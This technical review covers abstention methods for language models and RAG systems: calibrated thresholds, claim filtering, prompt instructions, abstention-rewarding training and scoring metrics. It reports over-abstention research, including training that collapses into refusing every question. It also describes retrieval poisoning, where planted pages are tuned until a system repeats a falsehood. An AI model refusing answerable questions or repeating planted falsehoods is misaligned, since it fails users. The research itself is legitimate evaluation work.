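
A developer might skip the confidence bound and take the largest threshold group whose error rate looks low enough on the calibration set. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) showed in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* that this can push the error rate above the promised limit, even when the calibration and new questions come from the same source. They examined a published rule that requires the number of errors plus one to be at most 20% of the number of answers. They calculated that the average error rate among answers would be 20.8% for an artificial set of questions and a calibration set of 25.

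The new method certifies a cautious threshold on separate data and then extends it by a limited number of answers. This can greatly reduce how many questions a model answers. With a 20% limit on the error rate on TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B answered 0.4% of the questions under the new method and 34.7% under the old rule, which had an actual error rate of 19.9%. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the old rule's error rate never went above 20.3%. Most developers would reasonably prefer the old rule unless they needed a formal guarantee. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) offers a compromise, with a guarantee that is only approximate for a calibration set of limited size.

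### Limiting wrong answers among all questions

Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, get a simpler guarantee by counting errors differently. They limit wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those on which the system abstains. For n calibration questions and a limit α, the system uses the lowest threshold at which

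(wrong answers stated + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α.

In the ten-answer example with a limit of 20%, one wrong answer gives 2 ÷ 11 = 18%, which passes, and two give 3 ÷ 11 = 27%, which doesn't. The system again answers the top seven. Adding 1 amounts to assuming the next answer will be wrong. The proof works because lowering the threshold can add wrong answers but never remove them, so, unlike selective accuracy, this measure can't change direction as the threshold falls.

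The guarantee holds on average over both new questions and possible calibration sets, so a developer who happens to draw an easy calibration set may exceed the limit for as long as they use that threshold. The guarantee also assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that the calibration questions and the new one were equally likely to come in any order. Questions drawn independently from the same source satisfy this assumption.

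An error rate calculated over all questions, including unanswered ones, can hide a high error rate among the answers given. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues set a 5% error limit and tested Gemini Pro, a model from 2023, on puzzles about when a person could have visited a place. They used two confidence scores. One came from asking the model how many of ten further sampled answers matched its main answer, and the other was the probability the model gave to the text of its answer.

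| Confidence score | Abstained | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching answers | 33.1% | 3.5% | about 5% |
| Probability of the text | 61.4% | 3.8% | about 10% |

Both scores stayed within the limit, but about 10% of the answers given under the second were wrong. The second also led to far fewer answers, probably because a long answer can have many equally good wordings, each with a low probability. On TriviaQA, where answers are short, the two scores performed about equally well.

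A simpler version compared the answers one pair at a time and counted the matches. With a 10% limit on TriviaQA, it abstained on every question, evidently because even the answers that matched all ten samples were wrong too often.

All these guarantees also depend on how accurately the calibration answers are marked. For the puzzles, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues had the language model compare each answer with the reference, and four of the 100 comparisons checked by hand were wrong. They allow for up to five percentage points of extra error from marking mistakes, so a 5% limit on the measured error means a limit of about 10% on the true error.

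### Guaranteeing that a correct answer is included

When a missing answer is worse than a wrong one, a developer can use similar statistical methods to keep recall high. *SAFER* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2025) returns a set of candidate answers and limits how often the set contains no correct one.

The method first finds how many answers the model has to sample for each question so that a correct one is usually among them. This step limits how often all the sampled answers are wrong, and the system abstains if even the maximum number of samples isn't enough to meet that limit. It then removes low-confidence answers, using a threshold that limits how often this step removes every correct answer. If the limits for the two steps are 5% and 10%, the overall limit on ending up with no correct answer is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 14.5%. With these limits, Llama-3.1-8B had no correct answer in its final set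 for 13.2% of TriviaQA questions. Removing answers at the 10% limit reduced the average set from 7.9 answers to 5.5.

The guarantee doesn't limit the number of wrong answers in the set. It also requires only one correct answer, so for the Michael Jordan question both "1963 or 1998" and "1963" alone would satisfy it. This suits a reader who will check the candidates, or a later stage that chooses among them, but when sources conflict, the set can still leave out a correct answer that only a minority of them support.

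### Deleting single claims

Withholding a long response because one sentence is doubtful wastes the rest of it. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) describes a method that deletes only the doubtful claims. A language model splits the response into separate claims, and each claim gets a confidence score, for example based on how often it recurs when the model answers the same question several times. The system deletes the claims that score at or below a cut-off and joins the rest into a new response.

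To set the cut-off, the developer finds the highest-scoring false claim in each calibration response, because deleting everything up to that score would leave only true claims. Suppose nine calibration responses give these scores, in order:

0.10, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.40, 0.45, 0.55, 0.70, 0.90.

The highest score given to a false claim in a new response is equally likely to fall in any of the ten positions below, between and above these nine scores, so it has an 80% chance of being no higher than the eighth lowest, 0.70. Deleting every claim that scores 0.70 or less therefore gives at least an 80% chance that the remaining text contains no false claim. The next table applies this to a response with five claims that score 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.60 and 0.40.

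| Chance that the remaining text is all true | Cut-off | Claims kept |
|---|---|---|
| at least 70% | 0.55 | 4 of 5 |
| at least 80% | 0.70 | 3 of 5 |
| at least 90% | 0.90 | 1 of 5 |

With only nine calibration responses, a system would have to delete everything to meet a 95% guarantee. Setting a cut-off at that level takes at least 19 responses.

Mohri and Hashimoto reported that guarantees of 80% to 90% left most of the original text in place. How much remains depends heavily on how much of the original was true. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) used eight ChatGPT-written biographies of little-known people, averaging 34 claims each. Human annotators had marked 43% of the claims as false. Even a perfect filter would have removed nearly half of the claims, and a real filter also removes true claims with low scores.

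*Large Language Model Validity via Enhanced Conformal Prediction Methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) describes two ways to keep more text. One is to train the scoring function so that the filter deletes fewer true claims. The other is to weaken the guarantee for responses that would otherwise lose too much. Weakening the guarantee is honest only if the system shows the reader the new level, because a response with a 60% chance of being free of errors looks the same as one with a 90% chance.

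These guarantees don't cover how deletions change a response's meaning. An empty response counts as a success because it contains no false claims. So does a response about fasting and diabetes that has lost its warning to patients, which is a real risk if fewer documents support the warning than the other claims. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping or deleting a claim and its qualification together.

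### When new questions differ from the calibration set

Every guarantee above requires the new questions to resemble the calibration questions. A change in how often sources conflict is enough to violate this requirement. Suppose that, among answers above the threshold, 4% are wrong when the documents agree and 25% are wrong when they conflict. If 10% of the answered questions involve conflict, the overall error rate is 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 25% = 6.1%. If a breaking news story raises that share to 40%, the unchanged system's error rate roughly doubles to 12.4%.

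Even before the change, the error rate on questions involving conflict was 25%. The guarantee covers only the average over all questions, so a system can meet it while doing poorly on disputed questions if enough of the others are easy. A developer with enough calibration questions of each kind could set a separate threshold for questions on which the documents disagree. This helps only if the system can recognise conflict, and it doesn't help when the search returns a single false page.

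Planted documents are a harder problem, because the person who plants them can test different texts until the system repeats the falsehood with high confidence. If planted pages cause wrong answers to 5% of the questions a system answers, a 5% error rate rises to 0.95 × 5% + 5% = 9.75%. The threshold may not stop many of these answers, because models can stay confident when given only a false page, as in the health study by Han and colleagues. A detector trained on one kind of evidence may also fail on another.

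A larger calibration set doesn't correct for a shift in the mix of questions, since it only measures performance on the old mix more precisely. *SAFER* acknowledges that its method would need further work to control errors after such a shift. Regularly replacing the calibration questions with recent ones helps with gradual changes. Adding planted documents to the calibration set gives some protection against similar attacks, but not against new kinds.

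### Reasoning models under a strict limit

Some systems use a second model as a detector, which flags answers that the retrieved text doesn't support. If the system withholds every flagged answer, the reader loses a good answer with each false alarm. A developer who wants to lose few good answers has to set a strict limit on false alarms. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) found in *Reasoning's Razor* that under such a limit, the detector can perform worse if it reasons before deciding.

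They compared detectors that gave a verdict immediately with detectors that reasoned first. Their "false positives" are supported answers that the detector wrongly flags, not wrong answers that the system states. The table shows the results for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, on six datasets of answers with reference texts.

| Detector | Accuracy | Unsupported answers caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
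| Without reasoning | 81.4% | 51.8% |
| With reasoning | 85.8% | 39.2% |
| Average of both scores | 86.0% | 58.0% |

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 answers are unsupported. If false alarms are limited to 1%, the system withholds nine supported answers with any of the three scoring methods. It catches 52 unsupported answers without reasoning, 39 with reasoning and 58 with the averaged score.

Reasoning improved accuracy but pushed the scores towards 0 and 1. In a related test on detecting unsafe text, a model at first gave a harmless request a 9% probability of being unsafe, but raised it to 99% by the end of its reasoning. When mistaken verdicts score as high as correct ones, no threshold can separate them. But the effect was not universal. On questions about COVID-19, QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of unsupported answers with reasoning and 26.6% without.

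Confidence that the model stated in words did worse than the probability it gave to its verdict. On several of the datasets of unsafe text, stated confidence caught nothing at the 1% limit, apparently because the model used too few distinct values to allow a fine threshold.

The disadvantage of reasoning shrinks as the limit on false alarms rises to 3% or 5%, and at higher rates a detector that reasons can perform better than one that doesn't. Reasoning is therefore most harmful where leaving out an answer unnecessarily has serious consequences. Where omissions do little harm, a developer can allow more false alarms and benefit from the higher accuracy. In either case, the detector checks only whether the text supports an answer, so it will pass an answer that accurately repeats false information from a page.

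### Whether readers prefer hidden or marked text

Once a system has identified doubtful claims, it can delete them or leave them in with a warning. Do and Geyer compared these options with 148 IBM employees. Each employee read four of the ChatGPT biographies in one of five versions and then judged whether a statement about each person was correct. They could check that person's Wikipedia page. The table gives the average results, with trust and completeness rated from 1 to 5.

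| Treatment of false claims | Trust in the system | Statements judged correctly | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left in, unmarked | 3.22 | 78% | 3.45 |
| Left in and highlighted | 3.23 | 66% | 3.39 |
| Left in, with the true claims highlighted | 3.31 | 78% | 3.61 |
| Deleted | 3.87 | 86% | 3.07 |
| Replaced with vaguer wording | 3.87 | 90% | 3.43 |

Readers trusted the system more when it deleted the false claims or made them vaguer, for instance by changing "moving to Paris in 1950" to "moving to another country in the 1950s". Readers of these versions also judged more statements correctly than readers who saw the false claims highlighted. The differences from the unmarked version in correct judgements, and all the differences in completeness, were small enough to be due to chance.

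The result favours omission, but the conditions were ideal. Human annotators had decided which claims were false, and the researchers reviewed the vaguer wording by hand. An automatic filter would leave some falsehoods in, and readers who trusted the shortened text more might be more likely to believe them. The biographies also contained simple factual errors rather than disputes between sources. In a dispute, deleting one side could mislead readers.

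Do and Geyer marked each deletion with "[..]" because people they interviewed beforehand wanted to know when something was missing. The study therefore supports visible deletion. A system that deleted claims without marking them might earn the same trust while leaving readers to assume the answer was complete.

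## Instructing and training models to abstain

A threshold is applied after the model has written an answer. A developer can instead have the model itself decide when to abstain, either by telling it in the prompt when to say "I don't know" or by rewarding it for doing so in training. Instructions are easy to add but often have little effect. Training has a much larger effect, but that effect is hard to control in advance or adjust later.

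### Stating the penalty in the prompt

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang and colleagues tested ten models, stating the scoring in the prompt. The penalty for a wrong answer, L, ranged from 0.1 to 100. Each model had to either answer and state its confidence or abstain. The questions came from GSM8K (school maths), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions in many subjects). The prompt didn't give the confidence threshold implied by the penalty, so the models had to work out, for instance, that at L = 10 they should answer only when more than 91% sure.

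Raising the penalty for wrong answers barely changed how often the models abstained or how confident they said they were. GPT-5-nano's decisions on the science questions departed furthest from the rule for when to abstain, which weighs confidence against the penalty. At penalties of 10 and above, its average confidence was 68%, so under the rule it should have abstained on nearly all of the questions, but it answered nearly all of them. Its decisions matched the rule on only 0.5%.

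An extra sentence telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) reports much the same result for 11 models. Even at a penalty of 100, they typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. All of these models are now old, and newer ones may respond better.

A developer can avoid this problem by asking the model for its confidence and applying the threshold in software. This usually helps, but it can make results worse when a model is underconfident. On the school maths questions, GPT-5-nano's average confidence was 81% although about 97% of its answers were right, and enforcing the threshold slightly lowered its score.

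### Telling a model to abstain when evidence is insufficient

Developers of RAG systems more often write an instruction about the documents, such as telling the model to abstain if they don't contain enough information. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested this on three small models (Phi-4-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B) with 500 questions from each of two standard sets, Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Every prompt contained five passages, and Setiawan varied the passages while keeping the question the same.

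- In the *supportive* condition, all five passage slots held text with the correct answer.
- In the *degraded* condition, three did, and the other two held related text without the answer.
- In the *missing* condition, no passage contained the answer.
- In the *misleading* condition, one passage supported a wrong answer and the other four contained no answer.

Setiawan made each misleading passage by replacing the correct answer in a real passage with a wrong one. For a question about who sang a song, Setiawan changed the singer's name from Tami Lynn to Anne Archer and left the rest of the passage the same. This worked cleanly for 532 of the 1,000 questions. The table shows averages over the models and question sets.

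| Instruction or check | Missing: answered | Misleading: answered | Supportive: answered | Supportive: correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of abstaining | 6.2% | 58.2% | 91.7% | 0.2% |
| Abstain if information is insufficient | 0.3% | 41.6% | 79.3% | 0% (baseline) |
| Same, after reasoning step by step | 0% | 37.8% | 78.5% | 5.3% |
| Compare with the answer from memory | 0.1% | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% |
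| Check passages against the answer from memory | 0.2% | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% |

Models given the instruction almost always abstained when the answer was missing. When a passage was misleading, they still answered 41.6% of the questions, and Llama-3.1-8B answered 74.3% of those from Natural Questions. Of the answers the models gave under this instruction, 63% repeated the planted falsehood and 3% were correct.

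The problem lies more in the instruction than in how well the models followed it. They had to judge whether the passages contained enough information, and a fluent false passage does. Setiawan had also told the models to answer only from the passages. Without passages, they got just 12% of these questions right, so they rarely had the knowledge to notice the error. Larger models know more and might do better, but Setiawan did not test any.

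The instruction also made the models withhold some answers when the passages were good. Of the 378 answers they gave only without the instruction, about 205 were wrong and 173 were right. Withholding them is a reasonable trade if a wrong answer does at least 0.84 times as much harm as a right answer does good, even before counting the benefit when a passage is misleading.

The checks in the last two rows add a second call, in which the model answers from memory. In the first, the system abstains if the memory answer differs from the answer based on the passages and has a confidence of at least 50 out of 100. This stopped most of the misleading answers but also discarded half of the correct ones, because the memory answer was often the wrong one. In the second, a separate model looks for any passage that contradicts the memory answer. This check discarded fewer correct answers, but it fails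 when the memory answer agrees with the false passage.

### Why rewarding only correct answers teaches guessing

Many developers finish training a model with *reinforcement learning*. The model answers practice questions, a program scores the responses, and each update makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. If a correct answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" always scores 0, so training favours guessing over abstaining.

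Penalizing wrong answers changes this. If each one loses L points and abstention still earns 0, the same guess earns 0.1 − 0.9L on average, or −0.8 at L = 1. The cost rule now applies in training, so the model scores best if it answers only when its probability of being right is above the threshold for L.

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) make the clearest comparison using retrieved documents. They trained two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, both with a penalty of 1 for errors. The first version's training counted abstention as an error, while the second's gave abstention a separate reward. Averaged over four question sets, the first version got 52.2% right and 47.7% wrong, and the second got 44.4% right and 18.8% wrong. The second version gave 7.8 fewer correct answers and 28.9 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions, which is worthwhile if an error is at least 0.27 times as bad as a correct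 answer is good.

### How accuracy, errors and abstentions change with the penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues call training with these three rewards *Reinforced Hesitation*. To test the effect of the penalty, they trained a separate copy of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, for each penalty value. They used 80,000 logic puzzles, two thirds easy and one third hard, in which some characters always tell the truth and others always lie. They prompted the model to say "I don't know" if it wasn't confident enough. The figures below are approximate because some come from the models' scores under different penalties.

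| Penalty in training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 16% | almost none |
| 1 | 78% | 3% | 20% |
| 5 | 66% | 0.6% | 33% |
| 10 | 60% | under 1% | 40% |
| 20 | none | none | all |

Most of the reduction in errors came from raising the penalty L from 0 to 1, which removed about 13 errors per 100 puzzles at a loss of about 6 correct answers. Raising it from 1 to 5 removed only 2 or 3 more errors and lost another 12 correct answers. At L = 1, the model also abstained selectively, on about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easy ones.

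Training failed at L = 20 because the model learned to always abstain, which scores 0. The model trained at L = 10 scores 0.56 points per puzzle even with a 20-point penalty for each error. It also came close to always abstaining, as its abstention rate rose to about 90% early in training before settling at 40%.

A system can use models trained at different penalties in sequence. It starts with the most cautious model (L = 10) and, whenever a model abstains, passes the puzzle to the next (L = 5, 2, 1, then 0). This *cascade* got 88.1% of the puzzles right and 11.5% wrong, using 2.2 model calls on average.

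The last model in the cascade almost always answers, so the cascade loses most of the caution that training produced. Compared with the L = 1 model alone, it gains about 11 correct answers per 100 puzzles and adds about 8 or 9 errors. That is worthwhile only if an error counts for less than about 1.2 correct answers. If the penalty for errors is higher, a developer can end the cascade at a more cautious model.

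Repeating the question to a single model works similarly, because its answers vary between attempts. Asking the L = 1 model until it answered, up to 64 times, raised its correct answers from 77.5% to 92.5% and its errors to about 7%, so about 79% of the added answers were correct. In a RAG system, however, every attempt would use the same documents, so a false page would mislead the model each time.

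### Why training can end in silence

*Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains mathematically how penalizing wrong answers in training can lead a model to refuse every question. This can happen when the model is right less often than the threshold requires, so that answering every question loses points on average. Training then makes the model less likely to answer overall, even when it can solve the question.

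Each update is proportional to the chance of answering multiplied by the chance of abstaining. This product is 0.25 when the two are equally likely, but about 0.01 when the model answers only 1% of the time, so learning nearly stops. Developers usually add a term that pulls the model back toward its original behaviour, but the same product weakens that pull. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from below zero toward zero, so the training curve seems to show improvement. Within ten updates in a live test, a model with 1.5 billion parameters stopped answering questions it could still solve.

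A common training method called GRPO can also cancel the chosen penalty for wrong answers. It samples a group of responses to each question, then adjusts each reward by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose a group contains one answer and seven abstentions, which earn 0. If the answer is correct and earns 1, its adjusted reward is (1 − 0.125) ÷ 0.331 = 2.65. If it is wrong and loses 9, its adjusted reward is (−9 + 1.125) ÷ 2.976 = −2.65. The penalty of 9 therefore acts like a penalty of 1, and the confidence threshold for answering falls from 90% to 50%. This happens once the model rarely answers. Mohamadi and colleagues used a variant without the division, so this effect doesn't explain their failure at L = 20, though the general drift toward abstaining may.

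*KARL* (2026) describes a related trap early in training, when many groups of responses contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Comparisons within these groups always favour abstaining, and once every response in a group is an abstention, there is no difference to learn from.

Researchers have tried to prevent this by changing the reward for abstaining.

- *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains search agents, pays more for abstaining on questions that an earlier version of the model usually got wrong, and less when the model is refusing too often.
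- *TIAR* (2026) makes the reward for abstaining positive when most sampled answers are wrong and negative when most are right. Abstaining still pays only when the chance of being right is below 50%, so this strengthens the incentive without raising the threshold.
- *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives abstention the same full reward as a correct answer. On that reward alone, answering never pays better than abstaining. The trained model still answered about 45% of the questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions, apparently because training also kept it close to its original behaviour.

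Che and colleagues prefer to take abstention out of training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence c. It receives one reward for being correct and another of 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second reward is highest on average when c equals the true chance of being right. The developer applies the abstention threshold only after training and can change it at any time.

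### Training for accuracy and withholding answers afterwards

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, tested a similar separation between answering and abstaining. They trained models only to answer correctly, with an ordinary two-way reward, then used a separate confidence score to decide which answers to withhold. The best-performing score came from a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal state whether an answer is right. SABER also uses internal states and has an adjustable threshold, but it doesn't retrain the language model.

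A model trained to abstain answers a fixed share of questions, so Zhang and colleagues set their threshold to match that share and compared the errors. The table gives averages over three models and three sets of factual questions.

| Abstention training | Its selective risk | Selective risk with a threshold, at the same coverage |
|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning (fine-tuning on "I don't know" labels) | 29.0% | 20.9% |
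| *TruthRL* (three rewards) | 26.9% | 26.0% |
| UCPO (rewards that change during training) | 32.0% | 22.6% |

The probe's advantage over *TruthRL* is small and came from the one reasoning model tested. On the other two models, the probe did slightly worse on average.

Abstention training can lower risk by correcting answers as well as by withholding them. Suppose a model would get 40 of 100 questions wrong, and the system withholds 40 answers, of which 34 would have been wrong. Six errors remain among the 60 answers given, a risk of 10%. If training also corrects three of those six, the risk falls to 5%. In the experiments, *TruthRL* owed its advantage to such corrections. About 84% of its abstentions were on questions the original model got wrong, and a good confidence score applied to the original model was equally good at choosing which answers to withhold. With either method, the other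 15% or so of withheld answers would have been right.

Abstention training was also hard to adjust. Zhang and colleagues retrained *TruthRL* with rewards for abstaining of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, which should raise the confidence a model needs before answering from 25% to 50% to 75%. The share of TriviaQA questions that Qwen3-8B answered fell only from 79.1% to 78.1% to 76.7%. Llama-3.1-8B answered more PopQA questions at the highest reward for abstaining than at the lowest.

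Accuracy training often made the model's own confidence signals less reliable, so the researchers had to refit the probe that produces the confidence score afterwards. A probe also requires access to the model's internal state. Without that access, a developer can sample several answers and measure how much they agree, which takes more computation for each question.

### Training on a single problem

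A model may need very little training to abstain if it can already recognise when it should. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, trained Qwen3 models on one arithmetic problem, which asks for the cost of a 36-minute payphone call but leaves out the initial rate.

1. The model writes 32 responses to the problem without any instruction about abstaining.
2. A frozen copy of the same model reads those responses after a two-sentence instruction to answer if the question is answerable and abstain if it isn't.
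3. Training moves the model's probabilities for each next word toward those of the copy.
4. The process repeats ten times, and the instruction is no longer needed afterwards.

The researchers tested the result on 340 answerable questions and 404 unanswerable ones, most of which were missing some information. The questions covered maths, history and graduate-level science.

| Qwen3-4B | Unanswerable: valid abstention | Answerable: correct | Answerable: abstained |
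|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47.0% | 90.6% | 0% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 74.8% | 90.3% | 0.6% |
| Trained on one problem | 86.1% | 87.1% | 3.2% |

Compared with the instruction, the training produced about 46 more valid abstentions and 11 fewer correct answers. This favourable trade-off depends on the mix of questions, since more than half of those in the test were unanswerable. If only 5% were unanswerable, the training would produce about 6 more valid abstentions and 30 fewer correct answers per 1,000 questions. It would then be better than the instruction only if a made-up answer did more than five times as much harm as a correct answer did good.

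A developer can adjust the result only by training again for more or fewer steps. Too many steps made the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, overcautious. Its accuracy was 80.4% after four steps but 73.1% after ten, below the 75.5% it reached with the instruction alone.

The methods compare as follows.

| Method | What changes | Measured cost in correct answers | Adjustable later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to abstain (Setiawan) | The prompt | About 6 per 100 questions with good passages | Yes, by rewording, but with uncertain effect |
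| Reinforced Hesitation at L = 1 (Mohamadi and colleagues) | The model | About 6 per 100 puzzles | Only by retraining or switching models |
| Accuracy training and a threshold (Zhang and colleagues) | The model, then a filter on its answers | About 15% of withheld answers | Yes, by moving the threshold |
| One training problem (Li and Gu) | The model | 3 or 4 per 100 answerable questions | Only by retraining |

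The third method is the best default for most developers, because the right penalty depends on the use and they can adjust the threshold to match. Users can adjust the threshold too if the product offers a setting for it.

### Abstaining too often, or only when told to

Training a model on refusals can make it decline questions it could answer. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on about 23,000 unanswerable and 57,000 answerable maths problems. It got 76.7% of answerable test questions right, but only 68.1% when the prompt also told it to abstain if necessary. A model trained with their own method, which teaches it to judge which of two pieces of reasoning is more reliable, got 85.2% right without that instruction and 84.0% with it.

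Li and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning that rewards abstention may teach a model the wording of refusal without the judgement behind it. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters this way and tested it on AbstentionBench, a collection of questions that often call for abstention. When the prompt mentioned the option to abstain, training raised the share of these cases in which the model abstained from 63.4% to 72.0%. When the prompt didn't mention it, the share rose from 43.2% to 48.2%. Most of the gap between the two prompts was therefore present before the abstention training.

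The payphone experiment is better evidence that a model can learn more than how to repeat a phrase. When Li and Gu restored the missing rate and trained on the otherwise identical problem, abstention on unanswerable questions was 45.8%, close to the original 47.0%. Training on short texts that lacked information but contained no maths raised abstention to an average of 76.7%.

The model also seems to have been capable of this judgement before the training. In its written reasoning, the original Qwen3-4B pointed out the missing information in almost four out of five unanswerable questions, yet it still made up an answer in 42.7% of those cases. After training, it did so in 4.5%. The ten updates taught the model to act on a problem it had already identified, so such training is unlikely to help when the model doesn't recognise that a document is false.

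### From missing knowledge to conflicting documents

Few of these experiments tested whether a model can choose between two answers that both have support, which is a different task from recognising that no answer is available.

| Experiment | Evidence given to the model | Conflicting evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Stated penalties (Wang and colleagues) | None | No |
| Instructions for RAG (Setiawan) | One false passage among irrelevant ones | Only between the passage and the model's memory |
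| Reinforced Hesitation (Mohamadi and colleagues) | A logic puzzle | No |
| *TruthRL* (Wei and colleagues) | Retrieved documents in half of the tests | Possibly, but not measured separately |
| Accuracy training and a threshold (Zhang and colleagues) | None | No |
| One training problem (Li and Gu) | A question, often with information missing | No |
| Comparing reasoning (Li and colleagues) | Search results, in one additional test | Yes, in that test but not in training |

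For that additional test, the models answered the CONFLICTS questions from Cattan and colleagues without further training. Li and colleagues expected a definite answer when the sources agreed or when some were outdated, and abstention when there was no consensus. The table shows the share of responses from models with 4 billion parameters that met this standard.

| Training | Sources agree | Some sources outdated | No consensus |
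|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 68.4% | 51.2% | 42.1% |
| Maths | 76.7% | 57.3% | 31.6% |
| Maths, then abstention | 75.5% | 57.5% | 39.0% |
| Comparing reasoning, then maths | 80.4% | 61.5% | 35.1% |

Training on maths made the model less likely to abstain when the sources disagreed. Abstention training, which used questions with missing information or false premises, recovered 7.4 of the 10.5 points lost and lowered the score by only 1.2 points when the sources agreed. So training a model to abstain when it lacks knowledge also helps when documents conflict, but the trained model still failed on 61% of the questions without a consensus.

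The standard is debatable, because a bare "I don't know" passes this test but would fail that of Cattan and colleagues, who want a summary of each side. The three-way reward likewise has no separate value for a reply that sets out both positions. A developer who wants such replies would have to reward them explicitly and include conflicting documents in the training questions.

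## Scoring systems that may answer, omit or abstain

The scoring method alone can determine whether a cautious system beats a bolder one. Suppose two systems are given the same 100 questions, each with one correct answer. System A gets 60 right and 30 wrong and abstains on 10. System B gets 45 right and 10 wrong and abstains on 45.

| Measure | System A | System B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (right ÷ all questions) | 60% | 45% | A |
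| Selective accuracy (right ÷ answered) | 60 ÷ 90 = 67% | 45 ÷ 55 = 82% | B |
| Hallucination rate (wrong ÷ not right) | 30 ÷ 40 = 75% | 10 ÷ 55 = 18% | B |
| Points when an error costs 0.5 | 45 | 40 | A |
| Points when an error costs 0.75 | 37.5 | 37.5 | tie |
| Points when an error costs 1 | 30 | 35 | B |
| Points when an error costs 3 | −30 | 15 | B |

A and B tie because A answers 35 more questions than B, with 15 more right answers and 20 more wrong ones, so about 43% of the difference is right. Under the cost rule, answers with a 43% chance of being right are worth giving only if the error penalty L is below 0.75.

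Accuracy never rewards abstaining, but selective accuracy can reward it too much. A system that answers one easy question correctly and abstains on the other 99 scores 100%.

The *hallucination rate* is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers and abstentions. It is easy to misread as the share of answers that are wrong. A system with 90 right answers, 8 wrong ones and 2 abstentions has a hallucination rate of 80%. One with 20 right, 20 wrong and 60 abstentions has a rate of 25%, although it makes two and a half times as many errors. The rate describes how a system behaves when it doesn't have the right answer, so a reader also needs its accuracy to work out how often it is wrong.

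### Scores for sets of answers

When a question has several valid answers, a response can be partly right. Exact match, the all-or-nothing score used on RAMDocs, ignores this. *F1* gives partial credit by combining precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × true positives ÷ (answers stated + valid answers).

*F-beta* adds a weight, β, for recall:

F-beta = (1 + β²) × true positives ÷ (answers stated + β² × valid answers).

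At β = 1 this is F1. A smaller β gives more weight to precision and a larger one to recall. The next table shows the scores for some replies to the question about Michael Jordan's birth year, for which 1963 and 1956 are valid answers and 1998 is false.

| Reply | Exact match | F0.5 | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963, 1956 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1963 | 0% | 83% | 67% | 56% |
| 1963, 1956, 1998 | 0% | 71% | 80% | 91% |
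| 1998 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

F1 ranks the reply that contains a falsehood above the one that leaves out the professor, and F0.5 reverses the order. "I don't know" and the false date both get zero on all four scores, so none of them can reward abstaining on the whole question.

Long responses can be scored all-or-nothing, as in exact match. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis scores one legal test by whether a document meets every criterion, and gives no credit if it contains any material hallucination. This suits work that someone will file as it stands, but the score doesn't show whether a failed document contained false claims or was merely incomplete.

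### The cut-off that F1 implies

A developer who tunes a system for F1 also chooses a confidence threshold, perhaps without noticing. Suppose a response contains S answers, T is the expected number of valid ones among them, and V is the expected number of valid answers in total. Using these expected counts,

F1 = 2T ÷ (S + V).

Adding a candidate with probability p changes this to 2(T + p) ÷ (S + 1 + V). The new value is higher when

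p > T ÷ (S + V),

and the right-hand side is half the current F1. The system should therefore add candidates, most likely first, until the next one's probability is no more than half the F1 it has reached. At that point F1 is at its highest, so the best cut-off is half the best attainable F1. Since F1 can't exceed 100%, the cut-off can't exceed 50%.

In the earlier example, the probabilities were 0.9 for 1963, 0.6 for 1956 and 0.3 for 1998, so V is 1.8. With 1963 alone, F1 is 1.8 ÷ 2.8 = 0.64, and 1956 is above the cut-off of 0.32. With both, F1 is 3 ÷ 3.8 = 0.79, and 1998 is below the new cut-off of 0.39.

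Lipton, Elkan and Narayanaswamy (2014) reached the same result for classifiers with calibrated scores in *Optimal Thresholding of Classifiers to Maximize F1 Measure*. They also pointed out that if a classifier can't tell valid candidates from invalid ones, accepting all of them maximizes F1. With 100 candidates that each have a 10% chance of being valid, accepting one gives an F1 of about 2% and accepting all 100 gives 18%, although 90 of the 100 are probably false.

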